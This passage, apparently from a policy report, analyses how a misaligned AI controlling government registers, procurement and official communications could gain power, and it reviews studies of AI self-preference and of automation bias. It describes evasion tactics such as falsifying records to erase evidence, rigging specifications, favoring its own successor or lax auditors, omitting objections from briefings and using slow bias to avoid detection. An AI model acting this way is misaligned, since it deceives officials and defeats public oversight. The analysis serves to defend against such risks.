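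The episode also shows how much power a certificate issuer has. Estonia had a good reason to suspend the cards of more than half its population, and most people who used them online renewed them. An AI that ran the certificate system could invent a security threat to justify a similar suspension. Officials would have to decide quickly whether the threat was real, and restoring the cards could expose people to fraud if it was.

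An issuer that kept copies of the secret keys could sign documents in other people's names, which would be less visible. In a separate case, the Estonian police replaced nearly 12,500 cards because they could not be sure that the keys existed only on the chips, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. The manufacturer denied breaking the rules.

#### Exclusion without a decision

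In India, poor people have missed out on subsidized food because identity checks failed. Aadhaar, the national identity system, gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Many shops that distribute subsidized grain must match a customer's fingerprint before handing it over. The check can fail because a laborer's fingerprints have worn down, the machine has no connection, or the family's ration card isn't linked to an Aadhaar number.

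The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomized experiment on Aadhaar identity checks for grain rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand, covering about 15 million people. The checks alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing, but they cut benefits by about 10% for people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number. The state later used data from the checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Less grain then went missing, but genuine recipients also got less.

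Nobody had decided that these families were ineligible, so they had no decision to appeal. An AI in charge of identity checks could exclude some people in the same way by making the checks slightly stricter for them, and the result would look like a technical problem.

### What the logs would show

Estonia connects its registers through X-Road, a system for exchanging data between organizations. RIA lists X-Road among the foundations for its project on AI agents. Each organization keeps its own data and exchanges messages through a special server, which signs them digitally. The servers at both ends log the messages with a timestamp. If the tax office asks the population register whether someone is alive, both keep a signed record of the exchange.

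These logs could help reveal what a misbehaving AI had done. If an agent at the tax office looked up thousands of people who had no tax case, the population register's logs would show the lookups, even if the agent had deleted the tax office's own records. If a false entry passed from one register to another, investigators could trace which organization sent it and when.

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. If an authorized official, or an AI with that official's permissions, records a living person as dead, X-Road will deliver the false information with a valid signature.

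X-Road's logs also don't record changes made within a single register. To find out who made a false entry there, investigators would need that register's own logs, which might not show which AI agent was responsible if several shared an account. Estonia's planned identity codes for agents could help identify those acting for citizens, but someone would still have to notice that an entry was false.

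### Records as evidence

Investigators rely on official records to work out what happened, so an AI that could edit them might hide its own misconduct. It could change the date of an entry or remove the link between two companies. It could also tamper with an investigator's identity records, leaving her to spend weeks dealing with banks and government offices.

Falsified records can be very persuasive. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, relying largely on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software.

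Reconciling records might be the most useful job for an AI that wanted to hide something. Suppose a land register and a tax register list different owners for the same house. An auditor could treat the mismatch as a clue. An AI assigned to fix such mismatches could change the correct record to match the false one. This would remove the clue, and the AI's managers might credit it with improving the data.

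The best protection is a copy that the AI cannot change, such as a paper archive, an old backup or a log held by another organization. Checking a sample of changes against the original documents would also help, as long as people or an unrelated system did the checking.

### The five tests

Control of a central register can affect a very large number of people and institutions. The Social Security database holds nearly 390 million records, and changes to it affect banks, insurers, employers and state governments that have no other connection with the agency.

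The AI would have more discretion in practice than it has formally, because sources can conflict about whether a person is alive or a citizen, and a bulk correction consists largely of such conflicts. Its formal discretion would be small because these questions have yes-or-no answers.

Whether and when misuse is noticed depends on whom it harms. Johnson found out he was listed as dead when money left his account. A voter might not learn that her record had been wrongly flagged until she tried to vote. A false entry that hides a company's real owner may, like an overpayment, draw no complaint.

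Officials can usually reverse one false entry within weeks or months, although copies may survive elsewhere. They would struggle to reverse millions, since each person might have to visit an office to prove they were alive. They also could not easily rerun an election. A state can fix flawed certificates faster if it can do so remotely, as Estonia can.

Official registers give a misaligned AI the most leverage when it is carrying out a plan, because other organizations rely on them instead of checking the facts themselves. Banks and agencies would soon stop relying on the records if the abuse were obvious, for example if millions of living people were suddenly listed as dead. A misaligned AI could therefore cause a great deal of disruption once, or keep a smaller amount of influence for years by falsifying only a few records.

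## What could be done with control of procurement and official communications?

An AI that ran an official register could change what other offices believed about a person or a company. An AI that controlled procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services, could influence which companies the state relies on for years afterwards. Control of official communications could also let it influence what the public and senior officials know.

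Neither Albania's AI minister, Diella, nor the Emirates' procurement agent appears to award contracts by itself. The U.S. General Services Administration (GSA) has larger plans and has asked suppliers about a buying platform with AI tools for as many as 250,000 users, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December*. The platform would cover common goods and services, on which agencies spend close to $500 billion a year, or roughly two-thirds of federal procurement. GSA would count it as a success if each contracting officer could manage more contracts, but officers would then have less time to check what the AI did on each one.

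### From a need to a contract

Suppose a benefits agency can't keep up with its phone calls. It first has to decide whether to hire more staff, simplify its letters so that fewer people call, or buy a phone bot. An AI that wrote the analysis of these options could make one look like the obvious choice.

Current models already tend to recommend AI when people ask them for advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. That may often be sound advice, so the study also asked the models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than similar jobs.

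The agency then writes a specification, which lists what the product must do. An AI could add a requirement that only one company can meet, which would decide the contest in advance. It could also leave out a term such as the agency's right to inspect the software, and bidders would have no reason to offer it.

When the agency then invites bids, an AI could set a deadline so short that only companies that already knew about the contract could meet it. Other companies might never find out that they had missed the chance to bid.

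Officials then score the bids. Prices are easy to compare, but the quality of each plan is a matter of judgment, and a few points can decide the contract. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department increasingly uses AI at this stage. *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* (Nextgov, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a trial in which three AI agents assessed a realistic $8.5 million proposal to a fictitious agency. One checked it against purchasing rules, another against executive orders, and the third for technical quality. The trial involved a single proposal, so it can't show whether the agents would rank several bidders fairly.

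An official normally approves the award, but her signature adds little if she always picks the bid with the top score.

After a government awards a contract, someone has to check the work, approve invoices, negotiate changes and decide whether to renew. An AI in this role could overlook a favored supplier's failures and record every minor mistake by another supplier.

Writing specifications and monitoring contracts probably give an AI the most room to influence procurement unnoticed. Losing bidders look closely at the scores, but few outsiders check for requirements that were left out.

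### Choosing the next AI system

A bad purchase is harder to undo than a wrong payment, which can sometimes be recovered within weeks. After a purchase, the agency comes to depend on the supplier as it moves its data to the new system, trains its staff to use it and closes the old one.

A model that helps an agency buy AI could influence the choice of its own successor. A misaligned model could recommend a later model from the same developer, or any model whose contract lets officials see little of what the model does. It could also favor a lenient bidder for the contract to audit the government's AI systems.

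Researchers have found milder preferences of this kind, though these don't show that any model is trying to gain power. Programmers often have to choose an online service, such as cloud storage, for the software they write. Of ten models whose developers have ties to companies that sell such services, six favored those companies' products when writing code, by up to 18.8 percentage points, according to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026). Later parts of a program tend to follow the early choices, so a model that writes an agency's software may settle which supplier the agency uses before the procurement office gets involved.

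Models may also favor whichever AI system they identify as. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair the names of AI systems with positive or negative words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude each strongly favored their own names. GPT-4o showed no such preference through the API, where nothing told it which model it was. It favored ChatGPT again when told it was ChatGPT, and Gemini when told it was Gemini. Similar effects appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Hiding a model's identity from it might therefore make it a fairer judge of AI suppliers.

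Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, found a preference in language models that could affect who supervises AI. They had a model rewrite only the introductions of 566 real CVs. All seven models tested preferred applicants who trusted AI over otherwise identical applicants who stressed checking its work and keeping people in charge. The effect was limited when qualifications also differed.

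Mao and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the members of company boards. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, while skeptical boards approved 14.9%. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. Human board members might vote quite differently, but an agency that let such a model pick its AI auditors could end up with auditors who ask fewer questions.

Independent testing could help. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI center will help GSA test advanced models in real federal work.

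### Do AI evaluators prefer text written by AI?

An AI that scores bids might also favor companies that used AI to write theirs. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 for this kind of preference, using ads for 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films.

Each model wrote its own version of every text. For the products, GPT-4 reduced the original ad to a list of facts, and the models wrote new ads from the list. Each model then saw a human version and an AI version together and chose a product to recommend, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. The researchers asked each question twice with the order swapped, because some models tend to pick the first option.

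The AI text might have been better, so the researchers also asked 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, to choose between the versions without telling them which one an AI had written. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI version.

| Kind of text | GPT-4's version: people | GPT-4's version: AI models | GPT-3.5's version: people | GPT-3.5's version: AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
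| Product ads | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is largest for product ads, the closest of the three to a company's bid, and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The panel was very small, with thirteen people, and Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues' *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) agrees that larger and more diverse groups should repeat the comparison. It also argues that a model is wrong to treat a style of writing as evidence that a product is better, whatever the cause.

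Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to find out whether models preferred their own writing in particular. They chose it about two percentage points more often than their general taste for AI text would predict, which could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of five points, but could not rule out one of three or less. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and none of the models came out after 2024.)

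This suggests that these models weren't favoring copies of themselves. It also means a government could not remove the bias by checking the results with another company's model, because that model would probably favor the same text.

### Research proposals, cover letters and grants

These experiments did not use real tenders. Research proposals are closer to tenders, because in both a reviewer has to judge a plan for future work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a scientist wrote one plan and three AI models wrote one each.

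Four human reviewers gave the human-written plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI-written plans 3.51. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones. Neither clearly favored its own developer, and Claude gave its highest marks to ChatGPT's plans. Both models also correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written each of the 32 plans, while the human reviewers recognized 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. A misaligned evaluator that wanted to favor AI-written bids might therefore be able to identify them without labels.

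The bias seems to shrink when evaluators have more information. In a hiring study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters and nine models scored them out of 10. The most favored writer gained 0.45 points on average when evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest gain fell to 0.12 when they also saw the CV. Even so, in the worst pairing of models, the choice of writer pushed about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates below weaker ones. A tender that includes prices, test results and past performance should leave less room for this bias than a written pitch alone.

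It is less clear how well AI judges quality. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was no worse than human reviewers at picking out which requests to use a neutron research facility in Tennessee were likely to lead to publications, at less than a hundredth of the cost. But when Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, introduced flaws into six British grant proposals, the AI reviewers largely missed problems with clarity. The AI feedback was mostly valid but leaned toward checking compliance.

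In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), AI scores matched the experts' average only weakly, but individual experts didn't agree much with one another either. With this much disagreement, a biased AI's odd scores would look like ordinary differences of opinion.

The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to sort grant proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Two human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring proposals, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and both experts consider it weak. This protects applicants whom the model scores too low, while any it scores too high still face three detailed expert reviews. A government could use similar safeguards for bids, though the savings would be smaller.

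### What rival bidders can challenge

Losing bidders have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Robles reports that one company has sued over a $450 million Army contract, alleging that the Army misused AI in awarding it.

But bidders may find it hard to prove such a claim. In a January 2026 case, a contractor challenging an award dropped its argument about AI, apparently because it lacked information, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*. The law firm suggests that bidders ask about AI at the debriefing, when the agency explains its decision. As of October 2026, no federal purchasing rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids (Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026)).

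PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful challenge to such an evaluation will probably turn on an agency's failure to document its decision. Such challenges would catch careless officials, but an AI can easily write a long, plausible explanation for any score. Rival companies also cannot challenge a contract award if they never heard about the competition.

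### Letters, alerts and chatbots

Some official communications with the public are much easier to check than others. Anyone can read published guidance and point out a mistake. A letter usually has one reader, who may not know the rules. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, which often nobody else sees.

In 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, tested New York City's chatbot for business owners and found that it told users they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. They could have missed the bad advice if the chatbot had given it only to certain users.

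Emergency alerts reach everyone at once, so a false one does damage quickly. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way and said it was not a drill. A worker had mistaken an exercise for a real threat, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert.

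The governor learned of the mistake two minutes later. The agency posted a correction on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20, and the governor, who blamed his delay on not knowing his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24, according to MPR News (2018). The agency did not send a correction through the alert system until 8:45.

A senator estimated that the false missile alert in Hawaii had frightened more than 1.5 million people (Maui Now's *FCC: No Reasonable Safeguards to Prevent False Missile Alert in Hawai'i*). Many calls to the emergency number did not get through (NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*).

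The correction therefore took 13 minutes to appear on social media and 38 minutes to reach people through the same channel as the false alert, even though everyone involved wanted to send it. An AI that controlled the alert system could refuse to send a correction. If it also ran the agency's social media accounts, officials would have to use television, radio or the police instead.

### Briefings, summaries and draft rules

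Ministers and senior officials cannot read everything, so they rely on briefings and summaries, and whoever writes these decides what to leave out. An AI that summarized 500 letters about a new road could leave out the one from an engineer who thought the bridge was unsafe, and the minister would have no reason to suspect the omission.

In a survey reported by the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast AI progress, 51% of government employees said they used AI at work daily or several times a week.

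Consultations are an obvious use for AI, since a department may receive thousands of responses. The British government said in 2025 that Consult, its own AI tool, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials had. That is useful evidence of accuracy on an ordinary topic. It is weaker evidence that a summary with the right themes would include every important objection, or that a model would be accurate if it had a stake in the outcome, as it might in a consultation on AI regulation.

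*Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether models' forecasts favor their own developers. When asked how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an answer about 3.2% higher if the question mentioned its developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. An official would not notice a 3% difference in one forecast, but a few companies supply most of the chatbots that US agencies use, so the same bias could affect many briefings.

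In April 2025 several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to calculate its new tariffs. The evidence was circumstantial. Critics thought the formula made little sense, and four popular AI models suggested it when people asked them how to set tariffs, according to the AI Futures Project. When the group wrote about this a few months later, the government had denied using AI but had not said who did the calculation.

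The claim is unproven, but one official could plausibly get a national policy from a chatbot in a few minutes, and no inventory of government AI would list that conversation as a trade decision.

### Slow bias or sudden lies

As with payments, a misaligned AI could act suddenly or interfere quietly for years. A sudden lie could help if the AI needed only a short period of confusion, as in Christiano's scenario of many systems failing at once. Otherwise it would usually be a poor choice, because other official channels would contradict it. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, officials corrected the error on other channels 25 minutes before they sent a correction through the alert system.

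Slow bias is safer for the AI but harder to turn into power. If an AI raised one company's chance of winning each contract from 50% to 55%, the company would win about five extra contracts out of 100, which could easily be luck. Over 10,000 contracts it would win about 500 extra, and anyone who added up the results could rule out luck. In practice the bias would be harder to spot, because nobody knows a company's fair chance of winning, and the AI could spread its favors among several companies.

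Journalists could expose misuse of procurement or official communications, but they usually need a document or someone with a complaint. Losing bidders and people who received bad advice can provide both. But a minister who has read a slanted summary probably doesn't know she has anything to complain about.

### The five tests

| Test | Procurement | Messages to the public | Advice to officials |
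|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States | Potentially everyone, within minutes | Few readers, but they decide for the whole country |
| Discretion | High over needs, specifications and quality scores; low over price | Low for alerts and standard letters, higher for chatbots | Very high over what to include |
| Visibility of misuse | Rivals examine awards; few people examine specifications | High for alerts, low for private answers | Very low unless someone reads the original documents |
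| Reversibility | Poor once the agency depends on the supplier | Corrections are possible, but people may already have acted | Good before a decision, often poor afterwards |
| Execution | The government must normally honor a signed contract | Depends on how far people trust the message | Depends on whether officials accept the advice |

Advice has no legal force, but it could help a misaligned AI gain the other roles. The model that summarizes consultations may also draft the briefing on whether to let AI score bids and how closely to check the scores.

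## Why do people obey official decisions made by machines, even wrong ones?

People usually obey an official decision because of the office that issued it, and few check whether it is right. Laws in several countries give decisions made by computers the same standing. In Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and the United Kingdom, public bodies relied on flawed systems to demand money from thousands of people who did not owe it, and British courts sent some of them to prison. It took years for lawsuits, journalists and public inquiries to stop all four.

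### Obeying the office

No government could collect taxes if it had to force every taxpayer to pay. Governments depend on legitimacy, the general acceptance that an office has the right to decide, which leads people to comply without force.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. He distinguished obedience based on tradition, on a leader's personal charisma and on law. Under legal authority, people obey a set of rules. They obey an official only because the rules gave her the job, and only in matters the job covers. A tenant whose council cuts her Housing Benefit may never learn who made the decision, and she doesn't need to admire that person to accept it. If the officer retires, her replacement's letters have the same authority.

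Weber wrote about human officials, but his account suggests why the public might keep obeying an office after a machine takes it over. Tenants who never knew the officer have little reason to treat the letter differently when software writes it. Weber compared a well-developed bureaucracy to a machine and thought that deciding cases without personal feeling was one of its strengths.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI's legitimacy as derivative, meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that use AI. On this view, people would not have to trust AI to accept an AI system in a benefits office. But when the system fails, they may lose faith in the office too. An AI system's failures can also be harder to fix than a person's. A hospital can fire or retrain an administrator who discriminates, but a biased healthcare algorithm had to be given a new objective.

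In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi explains why people pay taxes even when they could get away with cheating. She calls this quasi-voluntary compliance because taxpayers choose to pay, but know the state may punish those who don't. They are more willing to pay if they believe that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too.

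Levi's account implies a limit on what a misaligned AI could do with a tax office. The AI would inherit the public's willingness to pay taxes, but would start to lose it once many taxpayers concluded that the office was cheating them. Wrong decisions about a few thousand people might never reduce that willingness, because most taxpayers would not hear about them.

#### The people at the counter

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied government workers who deal directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers. They have more cases than time, and the rules don't settle every case, so they have to use judgement and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these habits in effect become the policy. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) similarly describes public administration workers as the contact point between Americans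 and their government.

In Colorado, an adjudicator handling an unemployment claim has to find out why the worker left a job, which often means sending questions to the worker and the former employer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report that many adjudicators had built their own banks of questions, for instance in spreadsheets, and edited them to fit each claim. These questions can affect who gets paid, though no statute contains them.

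This kind of discretion can be unfair, because two people with the same facts may get different answers. It also lets officials keep a bad rule from being enforced. A caseworker who sees that a demand for money is absurd can phone the employer, ask for another document or quietly let the matter drop.

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that when computers process cases, discretion moves to the people who design the system. If an AI system interprets the evidence, some of that discretion could move to a model whose reasoning even its designers may not fully understand. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that agencies undermine the state's right to govern through law if their use of AI weakens reason-giving, documentation and appeals. It argues that the result is "governance by no one" when decisions lack reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance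 of reconsideration.

### How the law makes a computer's decision count

Belief is only part of the explanation, since the law often requires people to comply with a computer's decision.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. The tax and social security codes have their own versions, which allow automatic decisions unless a case gives an official a reason to look at it.

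A German authority's decision takes effect once the authority has notified the person concerned. Even an unlawful decision generally stays in effect until the authority or a court cancels it, and only especially serious and obvious defects make it void from the start. The person normally has a month to object, after which the decision usually becomes final, even if it was wrong.

These rules also apply to human decisions, and for good reason, since nobody could safely build a house if a planning permit might turn out to have been invalid all along. But under these rules, a person who disobeys a wrong decision instead of challenging it in time is usually breaking the law.

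Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision that he or she could make under social security law. The law then treats the program's decision as the department head's own. It goes further than the German law in having no condition about discretion.

Australian courts have also had to consider an automated letter without such a rule. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to say a lump sum would settle his debt. He paid it, but the tax office then said the letter was a mistake and demanded interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office because, although an official had entered details into a template, nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so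 there was no decision for the man to rely on.

Together these rules favor the agency, since a provision like section 6A makes the computer's decision binding on the citizen, while the reasoning in *Pintarich* lets an agency disown a letter it sent. Some countries give people a right to have a person look at an automated decision.

Courts can also defer to computer evidence. In England and Wales, they presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Before Parliament changed the law in 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was reliable before they could use its records. The change made sense for ordinary devices, but when the evidence came from a complex system, defendants had to find faults in software they could not inspect.

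### Do officials check what the machine recommends?

Where a person still signs the decision, much depends on whether she would notice that the machine was wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favorably.

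An officer with 40 cases to finish today can approve a draft with one click, but must write her own reasons if she rejects it.

In three Dutch experiments, participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect, which researchers call selective adherence, was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

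The third Dutch experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If selective adherence is real, a misaligned AI could get officials to accept a false accusation by choosing a target they already suspect, even if they don't generally trust the AI.

#### A test with food aid questions

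The most detailed evidence comes from nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food aid and other benefits. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 of them on 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, based on errors that officials make in practice. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to each question from a simulated chatbot. Experts had checked the answers, so the researchers could set each chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

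Caseworkers without a chatbot averaged 49% accuracy. The best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, raised that by 27 percentage points, and even the worst raised it by 8 points, so an agency would have good reason to want such a tool.

Gosciak and colleagues measured the harm from bad advice on 35 questions where some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The control group got 38% of these questions right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by about 18 percentage points. The harm was worst on easy questions, where wrong suggestions cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds. Many caseworkers gave up an answer that they would probably have got right alone.

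Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and this did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. More experienced staff did only slightly better.

These caseworkers advise applicants on many programs and don't decide claims, so a government specialist might catch more errors. They also took the test under good conditions, with no client waiting, but more than a third failed a question meant to check whether they were paying attention.

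Magesh and colleagues built an AI tool that suggests follow-up questions to the adjudicators who decide Colorado's unemployment claims, and tested it in a trial using past cases. The adjudicators rated the tool highly, and those who used it did much better than the original handling of the cases. But adjudicators who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well. Staff opinions or a comparison with past performance alone would have made the AI look like a success.

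Training may help people resist wrong advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets judged AI advice more accurately and were less prone to automation bias. This may not hold for benefits officers, because the military invests heavily in training people to make decisions, and a tax office that automates because it has lost staff may not do the same.

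### Do citizens accept automated decisions?

Surveys suggest that most people don't expect much good from government AI. For the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), researchers asked people across member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things with AI. By far the most common answer, given by about 35%, was that they weren't confident of any of them.

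People expected efficiency more than fairness. On average, 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individual needs and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer expected fair treatment (35%), openness about how agencies use AI (34%) or protection of their personal data (32%). They were almost evenly split on whether humans would keep control of critical decisions. Many others gave neutral answers or said they didn't know.

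In an earlier OECD survey, about 40% of respondents thought using AI to help process and approve applications for social programs would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were unsure.

These surveys measure opinions about the future, not whether people obey a decision when it arrives. Someone who thinks government AI is unfair may still pay a bill it issues. More than 40% of Estonians had low confidence in their government's use of AI, although Estonia is one of the most digital states in the world. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its AI, which fits the idea that AI gets its authority from the government using it, but countries with high trust are not consistently more optimistic.

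#### How Bürokratt gains acceptance

Estonia's network of government chatbots, Bürokratt, shows how a state can make AI seem legitimate without asking citizens to approve it. França's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*, studied how government strategies, technical reports, news articles and other public documents described the project from 2020 to 2025.

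França found strong links between Bürokratt and elected politicians, through ministries, national AI strategies and official funding. The documents justified it mainly as useful, since people could get answers at any hour and deal with the state more easily. They often mentioned citizens, but as users. França found no example of citizens changing its design, and no visible way for them to challenge decisions about its data or its future.

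The documents described service in Estonian, with English and Ukrainian planned, but did not explain why Russian was absent. In the 2021 census, 40% of Russians living in Estonia spoke no other language.

França studied documents, mostly in English, so she could not say what Estonians think of the chatbots or whether officials consult the public in ways the documents don't mention. For a service that only gives advice, convenience may be enough. But if Bürokratt became the main way to apply for benefits, people would already be used to it, and the government might never have to ask whether they accepted it in that role.

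### The legitimacy paradox

Trust in an AI administrator might be highest when people are least able to check its work. Sahoo (2026) calls this the "legitimacy paradox" in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. The paper argues that governments hand decisions to AI partly because a system with a known objective looks more impartial than an official with personal opinions. That advantage is greatest when decisions are too complex for people to verify, such as how to divide a national health budget among thousands of treatments. Because nobody can show that the system is wrong, it appears objective, and nobody can hold it to account.

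Sahoo adds that a complaints process could make things worse. People might feel comfortable with more delegation because they see that complaints get a formal review, without noticing that AI systems do the reviewing and almost no complaint succeeds. He calls this "legitimacy laundering".

Sahoo argues for the paradox in a single paragraph and gives no data to support it. His paper includes a mathematical model and figures on US government spending, but they concern how institutions lose expertise, not whether trust rises as checking gets harder.

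The evidence is mixed. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers without help got only 22% of hard questions right, so they were poorly placed to check the chatbot. Yet with a chatbot that was always right, they still scored only 65% on those questions. If they had trusted the machine most where they knew least, they would have scored close to 100%. The OECD's respondents don't seem to regard AI as more impartial than officials, either. On the other hand, caseworkers' trust was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a system could win trust in some other way.

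Philosophers also use "legitimacy" to mean that an authority has the right to rule, whether or not people believe it does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies their theories to an AI far more capable than the people it governs. John Rawls required a government to justify its power with reasons that all citizens can follow, and they might not be able to follow the AI's reasons. Jürgen Habermas traced legitimate law to discussion among free and equal citizens, which the AI would replace. Joseph Raz thought that people can have good reason to defer to an authority that knows better, but only if they can still judge its performance.

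On all of these views, an AI could decide well and still lack the right to decide. Sahoo worries that the public might obey it anyway.

### Four systems that were wrong for years

Australia's welfare agency had long checked the income that people on benefits reported against tax records. Staff investigated roughly 20,000 discrepancies a year. From 2015 the government automated most of this work in a scheme known as Robodebt, which sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak.

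The system took a person's income for the year from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the next six months. Her average would be A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. She would then have to find old payslips to show that she owed nothing.

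Lawyers at the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way would not comply with the law, according to the royal commission that reported on Robodebt in 2023. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal canceled some of the debts, but the government neither appealed those rulings nor changed the scheme. It backed down in November 2019, just before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid. Section 6A could make a computer's decision count as the department head's, but the department still needed evidence for a debt.

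In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare allowances in advance and checked later whether parents qualified. From 2013 a risk model helped to choose which claims officials would examine, and its score depended partly on whether a parent was Dutch. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who received a flagged claim did not learn why the model had picked it. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019, and its judges later acknowledged that they had done so for too long.

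Michigan's MiDAS system began searching unemployment claims for fraud in October 2013. When a worker's account differed from the employer's, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. If no reply came within ten days, it could rule that the worker had committed fraud, with no human involvement. The state then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times their value, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Magesh and colleagues report more than 20,000 false accusations and fines of up to $100,000 for some people. When the state reviewed the fraud rulings MiDAS had made alone, it overturned 93% of them.

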